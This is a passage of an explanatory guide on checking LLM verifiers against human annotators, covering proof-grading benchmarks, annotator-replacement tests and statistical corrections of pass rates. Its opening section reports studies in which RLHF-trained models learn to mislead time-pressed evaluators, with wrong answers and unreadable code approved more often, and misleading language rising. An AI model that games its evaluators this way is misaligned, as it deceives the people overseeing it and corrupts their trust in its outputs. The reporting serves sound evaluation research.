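Training can make the problem worse, because it reinforces whatever earns approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong outputs harder for people to catch. The study used two small models with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

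For the stories, the researchers trained the policy against two verifiers, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgments to train a verifier for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

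Thirty-five freelancers judged the story answers, with three minutes each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes each. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The true labels came from readers with no time limit and from a much larger set of tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
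|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific verifier | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general verifier | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and the trained model's code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs improved and misled people far less often.

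The evaluators worked under difficult conditions. A typical story had about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read. Even before training, they misjudged more than 40% of the story answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A later reanalysis by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on the story results. They examined the code and found that the verifiers received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the verifiers couldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

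They repeated the training with the general verifier, a newer model and the full stories. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific verifier, or the programming experiment, where about a third of the problems were also missing their endings. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

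The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but better evidence of what happens when the training signal can't detect wrong answers. The signal can also fail in this way without a bug in the code. Annotators who have three minutes for a document that needs fifteen will often judge an argument by how it sounds, and a verifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

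*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Misleading language also became more common in all four forms the paper measured, including vague qualifiers and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

### Proofs, where experts can settle the question

Mathematical proofs are useful for studying this problem. A false proof can look convincing, but an expert with enough time can usually tell whether a proof is correct, so researchers can compare verifiers' judgments with something close to the truth.

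Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench from 145 competition problems and 435 solutions written by three models. Five experts with a background in mathematics competitions scored the solutions from 0 to 7. They used a marking scheme that a model had drafted for each problem, but could give full credit to other valid approaches. More than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

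The researchers then looked for the best way to grade with a language model. The table shows the results of giving OpenAI's o3 different materials.

| Materials besides the problem and solution | Mean error, in points | Average bias, in points | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
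| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

Without the materials, o3 inflated the scores of the worst proofs most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. The final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both materials and takes the median of five runs, which reduced the mean error to 0.926. A team grading new problems might not do as well, because ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the experts, and o3 was less accurate when Ma and colleagues gave it newly generated ones.

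ProofGrader was also tested on best-of-n selection. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored all 464. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62 points out of 7. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, and those of a verifier that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. Such labels can't rank two proofs that are both labelled correct or, on hard problems, two that are both labelled incorrect.

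Graders have improved since. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies expert-graded solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and reports that its grader, MABGrader, reduces grading error by 14% compared with ProofGrader.

Results in university mathematics were less encouraging. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs of 272 problems. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the seven judges with the experts. The rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick follow from the other figures.

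| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 Pro passed the smallest share of flawed proofs, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts' partly because the flawed proofs it passed offset the correct proofs it rejected. Stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are probably out of date.

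The gap between the judges' scores and the experts' also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised missing steps that any specialist would fill in. A single correction for leniency would therefore make the scores in complex analysis less accurate.

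Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better rubrics hardly help, because GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 with one rubric and 0.67 with a stricter one. That comparison can't support so broad a conclusion, because the judge had a rubric both times and the stricter one penalised advanced theorems that the experts' own rubric allowed.

### Good averages, unreliable single grades

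Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that a model grader can rank systems well even when models often misjudge single proofs. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines and had it score proofs by 14 public models. The models' average scores from Gemini correlated with their average scores from human experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

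Models sorted a separate set of 1,000 proofs into four categories, from incorrect to correct, without reference solutions or guidelines. The best model, o3, matched the experts 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The difference comes partly from the missing materials and partly from averaging. If a grader's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in an average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend their grader for evaluating models, but advise people to verify individual grades.

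Experts are also an imperfect standard. In *GTBench* (2026), experts judging graph theory proofs agreed with each other only moderately, about as well as they agreed with a language-model judge. On some topics, the judge and the experts also disagreed about which kind of mistake was most common.

### Better labels

Expert labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent about three-quarters of an hour per proof.

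Even expert labels can reward a verifier for something other than checking proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) examined an existing set of human-graded proofs. They wrote a rule that called a proof correct if it contained three hyphens in a row and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle", and incorrect otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because the models that wrote the best proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

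After a verifier was trained on these labels, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on a harder set. But on problems with known final answers, where each problem had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which could be chance. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier had similarly learned to spot carelessly written proofs rather than false ones. A team can guard against this by testing the verifier on right and wrong outputs from the same model for the same problem.

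The labels also limit how good a verifier the set can measure. Human accuracy on the set was an estimated 90.4%, and one model already scored 87.7%.

More time should help when annotators have been skimming, as in Wen and colleagues' story task, but it can't replace missing knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. They still caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

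References make judging easier for people too. Contractors who rated critiques of the code agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. For the tenants' chatbot, the equivalent would be to attach the relevant section of housing law to each question before annotators see the answers.

### Help from a model, and the risk of deference

A team can also have a model help its annotators. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When second annotators reviewed flawless answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had selected the suspicious answers, so the difference between the two rates doesn't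 measure how much a critique helps on a typical answer. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

One objection is that assisted annotators may just adopt the model's view. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer every time, which would defeat the purpose of having them. Some annotators in the Universal Verifier study may have deferred after reading the verifier's reasoning.

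Annotators who defer to the verifier would also inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose a verifier is wrong about 10 answers in 100, and annotators working alone would catch all 10 mistakes. If they see its verdicts and accept five of them that are wrong, its measured accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, although the verifier hasn't changed.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help cause this. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and verdicts were scored against labels from more careful raters. A model that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, single raters 75.1%, and a majority of raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the majority's verdicts on those sentences and the model's on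 the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the model's output for these hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence didn't mislead them. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The objection therefore holds for verdicts with explanations, but not for evidence alone.

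Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters judged the hard sentences. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and some raters had taken part before. In a further round, unassisted raters' accuracy had improved to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped raters on the hard sentences, and seeing the model's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

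This suggests some precautions for assisted labelling. The interface should show sources without the assistant's verdict. If it does show the verdict, it should ask for the annotator's own first, which Jain and colleagues note can reduce over-reliance. The assistant should be a different model from the verifier under test, so that the verifier's own mistakes are less likely to enter the labels and then count as agreement. The team also needs some unassisted labels throughout, to detect when assistance no longer improves the labels.

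### Checkable facts

A team can ask about facts that people or programs can check, instead of asking which answer is better. This makes the task much easier. In Luong and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human grade on 791 of 800 short final answers when it compared them with known ones. For the question about the tenant's deposit, an annotator could check whether the answer gives the 14-day limit and whether the law it cites exists. DeepSeekMath-V2 made a similar change by having a second model check whether reported faults were real.

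Such checks cover only the questions someone thought to ask. The students in Wen and colleagues' study ran the programs and got accurate test results, but their few simple tests missed errors that a larger set would have found.

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In 2025, Ma and colleagues called automatic translation into such languages brittle, but AI systems have since translated major new proofs into Lean. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

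### Questions without an expert answer

Some questions have no truth for an expert to find. Jain and colleagues point out that people are right by definition about their own preferences. If a reader finds one of two accurate explanations clearer, a verifier that predicts the opposite is wrong, however capable it is. Experts also can't settle conflicts of values, such as the psychiatrists' disagreement over whether a chatbot must state that it is not a professional. For these questions, agreement with people remains the right measure, as long as their preferences are stable and the team specifies which people it means.

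A preference that depends on a false belief is different. The annotator who chose the fluent answer with 600 mg of painkiller presumably thought the dose was safe, and would change her mind if she saw the dosing table. A team can test for this by giving annotators the relevant facts and asking them to choose again. If a choice changes, it was partly a judgment of fact, and the team should replace the label.

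Other questions have a true answer that no expert knows yet, such as whether a research plan will succeed or a new housing policy will lower rents. Experts who agree on an answer may all be wrong. If the outcome will eventually be known, the team can store the verifier's verdicts and score them against it later. Until then, the team should report the result as agreement with experts, not as accuracy.

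## Deciding whether the verifier can replace an annotator

Many teams use a fixed cut-off, such as at least 80% agreement with people, to decide whether a verifier can take over some of the labelling. This is too easy on some tasks, since a verifier that passes everything will reach 80% if nine in ten answers are good. It is too hard on tasks where people agree with each other only 60% of the time, because they would often fail it themselves.

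In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) instead propose that the verifier can replace an annotator if it represents the other annotators at least as well as one more person would. In one of their datasets, crowd workers chose among 16 ways in which two words might be related, and pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label 39% of the time, yet it passed the test. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time but failed the test. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model's average kappa with three annotators was only 0.44, but it represented the group better than each of them did.

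### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test needs at least three annotators and a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100.

1. Leave one annotator out. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the verifier, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
2. Count the items on which the verifier did at least as well as the person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the verifier. Ties count for both.
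3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the verifier's result is higher than the person's reduced result by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with stricter limits because several tests give the verifier several chances to win by luck.
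6. The verifier passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Step 4 uses a paired t-test. Its statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the person's result minus the verifier's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each mark the same 100 answers from the tenants' chatbot as acceptable or unacceptable. They all agree on 64 answers, and the verifier gives the opposite label on 12 of those. On the other 36, one person disagrees with the other two. That person is Ana 18 times, Ben 12 times and Carla 6 times, and the verifier matches the majority in 15, 10 and 4 of those cases, respectively.

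With two possible labels and three annotators, the verifier loses to an annotator only when it disagrees with all three, and wins only when it agrees with the other two and disagrees with that annotator. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good for the verifier if it were really worse than the annotator by the full allowance, here 0.15.

| Person left out | Verifier closer to the others | Person closer | Tied | Verifier's result | Person's result | p-value | Limit | Verifier wins |
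|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 12 | 73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.0004 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 10 | 12 | 78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Carla | 4 | 12 | 84 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.039 | 0.027 | No |

The limits come from the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins below 5%. Without this procedure, the verifier would also have beaten Carla. The verifier still beats two of the three annotators, so it passes.

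This pass depends on the allowance. With ε = 0.1, the verifier would beat only Ana, so it would fail. Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models and found that almost none passed on any dataset with ε below 0.05, while almost all passed with ε above 0.3. The team therefore has to choose ε before it sees the labels, and be able to justify the choice by the cost of labelling and the consequences of mistakes.

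On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed the test with some form of prompt. Results also varied between questions about the same items. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about asymmetry and irregular borders.

The basic test can also be far too easy to pass when one label dominates. In one set of summaries, experts gave 89% a 5 for consistency, so a verifier that always answered 5 would have passed. If only 5 of the chatbot's 100 answers were unacceptable, a verifier that accepted everything could contradict all three annotators at most five times, and would pass without catching any of the unacceptable answers. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to items with rare labels.

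### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the verifier with each annotator separately, so each annotator has to label many items that the others also label. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who rated only 10 pairs each, too few for the separate tests to be informative.

In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) solve this by pooling the labels. Their test, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. It would therefore work on the 300 checking pairs in the tenants' chatbot project, whichever three of the six annotators labelled each pair.

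1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the verifier's label replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate the agreement within the human panels and within the mixed panels. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, subtracts chance agreement but works for more than two annotators.
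5. Repeat this several hundred times. The verifier passes if the mixed panels' agreement stays within the allowed loss in at least 95% of the repetitions.

With three labels per item, the allowed loss in agreement is 0.1 × (1 − human agreement). If human agreement is 0.60, replacing one annotator with the verifier is allowed to lower it by up to 0.04.

This test can be stricter than the older Alternative Annotator Test. Suppose half of the labels in the invented example are "acceptable". The three annotators' agreement is then 0.52, and replacing one of them with the verifier lowers it to 0.49. The loss of 0.03 is within the allowed 0.048, but with 100 answers it is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, so the true loss could be above the limit. The verifier would therefore fail this test, although it passed the older one on the same labels.

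Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the right labels and could make the verifier more or less accurate than the human annotators. Of the more accurate verifiers, 88% passed with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones passed at any of the sample sizes. These tasks had four possible labels. With two labels, only 82% of the more accurate verifiers passed with 200 items, so a team that collects pass/fail judgments should plan for more than 100.

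The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Every model passed at predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging how persuasive an argument was. Among models that passed with 300 items, about 100 were typically enough to pass. Because this analysis left out models that failed with 300 items, it doesn't show that 100 are enough to give every good verifier a fair chance.

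One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

AltRA-Test and the older test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases across nine datasets where both could run. They accepted similar numbers of models overall, but on a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the older test accepted none. A team should therefore also choose its test in advance.

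Both tests let a verifier pass if it is better than the annotators. The Statistical Turing Test, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), instead checks whether the verifier's labels are interchangeable with people's, so a verifier that raises agreement too much fails. This test suits studies of how opinions vary, but not teams that want more reliable labels.

### Choosing the items to label

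The items that people label are usually chosen at random, but a small random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap labels from other models to reduce this risk.

Suppose a team has 300 answers and can afford expert ratings for 25. The verifier and several other models first rate all 300, and the team calculates how well the verifier agrees with the other models. The team then draws 20 random sets of 25 answers and repeats the calculation on each. The experts rate the set whose result is closest to the result for all 300. The method works if a set that is representative of the verifier's agreement with other models is also representative of its agreement with people.

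In tests with 5 to 50 human-labelled items, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random sampling. It needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels to match the accuracy of 50 randomly sampled ones, which would save about $1,040 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. But Metric Match was closer to the true value in only 53.8% of trials, so a team that uses it once could easily get a worse estimate than with a random sample. On some datasets, it was also worse on average.

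Metric Match estimates agreement, and Unell and colleagues used those estimates to accept or reject verifiers at fixed cut-offs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A team using it this way still has to choose a cut-off. Metric Match's samples are also unsuitable for the two replacement tests, which assume that the items were drawn at random. It is more useful during development, when a team wants a rough estimate of agreement for each new version of the verifier.

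Each new version also gives the team another chance to pass by luck. If 20 inadequate prompts each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that comparing more candidates takes more validation labels. When Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt on each dataset, passes rose from 71 to 95 of 201, and some of that increase may be luck. A team can avoid these extra chances by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the replacement test once on another.

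### When the annotators are the problem

Careless annotators make the Alternative Annotator Test easier to pass. In the invented example, Carla was the only annotator the verifier failed to beat. If she had reversed a random quarter of her answers, the verifier would have been closer to the other two annotators on about 16 answers instead of 4, and Carla would have been closer on about 10 instead of 12. The same verifier would then have beaten all three annotators.

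If all the annotators are careless, the labels may be so noisy that a decent verifier fails. But AltRA-Test allows a larger loss when people disagree more, so a useless verifier can pass if human agreement is close to zero. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a verifier that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed 62–92% of the time when it was below 0.05. They recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues advise teams to publish the level of agreement among annotators alongside the test result, so readers can see how demanding the comparison was.

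Neither test can detect errors that the verifier shares with the annotators, and both penalise a verifier for rejecting a wrong answer that all three annotators accepted. An expert could review the 12 answers on which the invented verifier disagreed with all three annotators to determine who was wrong in each case.

Calderon and colleagues offer a variant of the test for cases where an expert can label the whole sample, using the expert's labels as the standard. A housing lawyer could mark the 100 answers, and the test would compare how well the verifier and each annotator match the lawyer's labels. Weak annotators would still make the verifier look good by comparison, but errors they share with the verifier would no longer count in its favour.

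Pooling the labels can also hide the fact that a smaller group of annotators judges differently. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed AltRA-Test with all 123 annotators pooled. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. They failed narrowly, and even a good verifier could fail one of 13 tests by chance, so the results are a reason to collect more labels from that group but don't prove bias.

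### What a pass permits

If the verifier passes, it can replace one annotator for the same question and the same kind of output. For the tenants' chatbot, two people and the verifier could label each new answer instead of three people.

A verifier that is only as good as one annotator doesn't justify replacing the whole panel, because it would be less reliable than a majority vote, which averages out individual mistakes. Running the verifier three times, or adding similar models, may not close the gap. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel of models with only a few effective votes.

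Passing the Alternative Annotator Test also doesn't show which errors the verifier makes. Suppose the three annotators all rejected 32 of the answers, and the 12 on which the verifier contradicted them were all among these. The verifier would have accepted 38% of the answers that everyone rejected and still passed. The team needs to check specificity separately before it uses the verifier to release answers to tenants. A pass also doesn't guarantee that the verifier's average score is accurate, so measurements based on it may still need correcting with human labels.

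A verifier that agrees with annotators on one question may not agree with them on another question about the same outputs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of two experts on how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Where the experts agreed, the model matched them 84–96% of the time on most questions, but only 44.9% of the time on one with four possible answers. When the researchers reduced that question to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, agreement rose to 85.2%.

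Each kind of output also needs its own test. If the team samples only questions about deposits, a pass isn't evidence that the verifier can replace an annotator on questions about evictions. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for all the comparisons together. Five domains with three annotators each would make 15 comparisons. The team also needs a new sample when the chatbot changes, particularly after it has been trained against the verifier.

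## Combining the verifier with a smaller number of human checks

A verifier that makes too many mistakes to work alone can still reduce human checking. If a team only needs an average, such as the share of acceptable answers from the tenants' chatbot, people can label a small random sample and use it to correct the verifier's estimate. If the team has to decide about each answer, people can check the ones where the verifier's confidence is lowest.

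### Correcting a pass rate

The earlier verifier, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, passes 41% of answers from a system whose answers are good 30% of the time, as before. It passes 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 83% of answers from a system whose answers are good 90% of the time. The pass rate is 11 points too high for the weaker system and 7 points too low for the stronger one, so the measured gap between them is 42 points instead of 60.

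Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two systems, this gives 0.21 / 0.70 = 30% and 0.63 / 0.70 = 90%. The denominator measures how well the verifier separates good answers from bad ones. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the denominator would be only 0.20, and a one-point error in the observed rate would become a five-point error in the corrected rate. If the denominator is zero, the verifier passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about quality.

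The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a random set of answers that both people and the verifier judge. The corrected rate is therefore uncertain for two reasons: the verifier has judged a limited number of answers, and people have labelled a limited number. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies, includes both. Leaving aside some small-sample adjustments, it extends on either side of the corrected rate by 1.96 times the square root of

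[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate, n the number of verdicts, θ the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The calibration sample contains m₁ good and m₀ bad answers.

Suppose the team has 10,000 verdicts and 500 human labels for the system whose true rate is 30%. About 150 of the labelled answers are good and 350 are bad. The margin of error is 4.9 points. The limited number of verdicts accounts for only 8% of the variance, so running the verifier on a million answers would barely reduce the margin.

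If the team ignored the verifier and reported the share of the 500 answers that people accepted, the margin of error would be only 4.0 points. The corrected estimate is less certain because it uses the human labels only to learn the verifier's error rates and ignores the most direct evidence in the sample, which is how many answers people accepted. Reporting the verifier's raw verdicts would be far worse, because the team would announce 41%, give or take 1 point, when the true rate is 30%.

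### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sets of data, but it subtracts the verifier's mean error on the calibration sample from its pass rate on the large set. Suppose that, of the 500 sampled answers, people accept 32% and the verifier passes 43%, so its mean error is +11 points. If it passes 41% of the other 10,000 answers, the estimate is 41 − 11 = 30%. The verifier's pass rate was two points higher on the sample than on the large set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher share of good answers, and the method adjusts for that.

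Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method is always more precise than the correction formula. They also analyse a weighted version:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + w × (verifier's rate on the large set − verifier's rate on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting w = 0 leaves the verifier out. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the human labels. In this example it is about 0.58, which gives 32 + 0.58 × (41 − 43) = 30.8%.

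The table gives the margins calculated from the published variance formulas for 500 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. The figures in brackets are the numbers of human labels needed to get the same margins without a verifier.

| Method | True rate 30% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 points (500) | ±2.6 points (500) |
| Correction formula | ±4.9 points (340) | ±4.0 points (210) |
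| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points (620) | ±2.9 points (400) |
| The same with the best weight | ±3.1 points (840) | ±2.2 points (710) |

At a true rate of 30%, unweighted prediction-powered inference helps as much as 120 extra human labels, and using the best weight raises that to 340. At 90%, the unweighted method does worse than the human labels alone, because the verifier's errors vary more from answer to answer than quality does. The weighted method avoids this problem, so it is the better default. However, its weight has to be estimated from the data, and with only a few dozen labels, an unreliable estimate can cancel the gain.

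*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative for small samples. The method estimates the system's failure rate and the verifier's error rates together, using the human labels to restrict the error rates to a plausible range. This can bias the result slightly, but makes it less variable. The method reduced mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods, and by up to 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the verifier's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

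The correction formula's one advantage is that it can stay accurate when the calibration sample is out of date. Suppose people labelled the sample when 30% of the chatbot's answers were good, and the chatbot has since improved to 90%. The verifier now passes 83%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old mean error of 11 points and gives 72%. The weighted version gives 54%, because it starts from the old human labels. The correction formula gives 90%, because it depends on the verifier's error rates for good and bad answers and not on how many of each the sample contained. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason. But it works only if those error rates have stayed the same, which a team can't assume when the new answers are longer or harder to judge.

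### The factor-of-two limit

More verdicts can't make up for too few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even unlimited verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and people's. In the example with a true rate of 30%, ρ² is 0.43 and the factor is 1.74. The 500 labels could therefore never be worth more than about 870, and 10,000 verdicts already make them worth 840.

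Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the verifier agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system it evaluates produces good outputs. The verdicts can then reduce the number of labels a team needs by at most half.

To see why, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the verifier also judges 90 correctly. The verifier then makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. In the best case, it rejects all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones, so half its rejections are wrong and the factor is 1.8. In the worst case, it passes everything, so it is right 90 times but its verdicts don't help identify the bad answers.

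The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that their labels are yes or no, and that the method gives an unbiased estimate using only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the outputs. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to verifiers that return probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The example system with a true rate of 90% meets the accuracy condition because the verifier agrees with people on 89% of the system's answers, and the factor is 1.45. The 30% system doesn't meet the condition because agreement is 83%, though its factor is still below 2.

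A verifier can do much better when checking is easier than producing the output. For example, one that compares short final answers with known ones could reach a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98, which would make the factor about 11 at a true rate of 30%. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor exceeded 2 only when strong models judged clearly weaker ones. The tests used models from 2024 and earlier, but the proof applies to any verifier.

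The same paper shows that ranking systems by a verifier's raw verdicts can put them in the wrong order even when its agreement rate with people is high. If the verifier agrees with people on 90% of each system's outputs, its errors could raise one system's score by 10 points and lower another's by 10, so the order is certain to be right only when the true difference is more than 20 points. A team that wants to compare systems with similar scores therefore needs human labels for each of them.

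Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured the savings in human labels with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 combinations of judge and evaluated model. With the correction formula, the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56. Claude Sonnet 5 judged roughly 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a team using its verdicts would have needed four times as many human labels as a team that ignored them. On questions with images, no combination saved any labels.

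These results understate what a verifier can contribute, because the weighted method would not have needed more labels than using human labels alone. They also leave out the cost of the verdicts. For the six combinations that saved labels, the verdicts were worth buying only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

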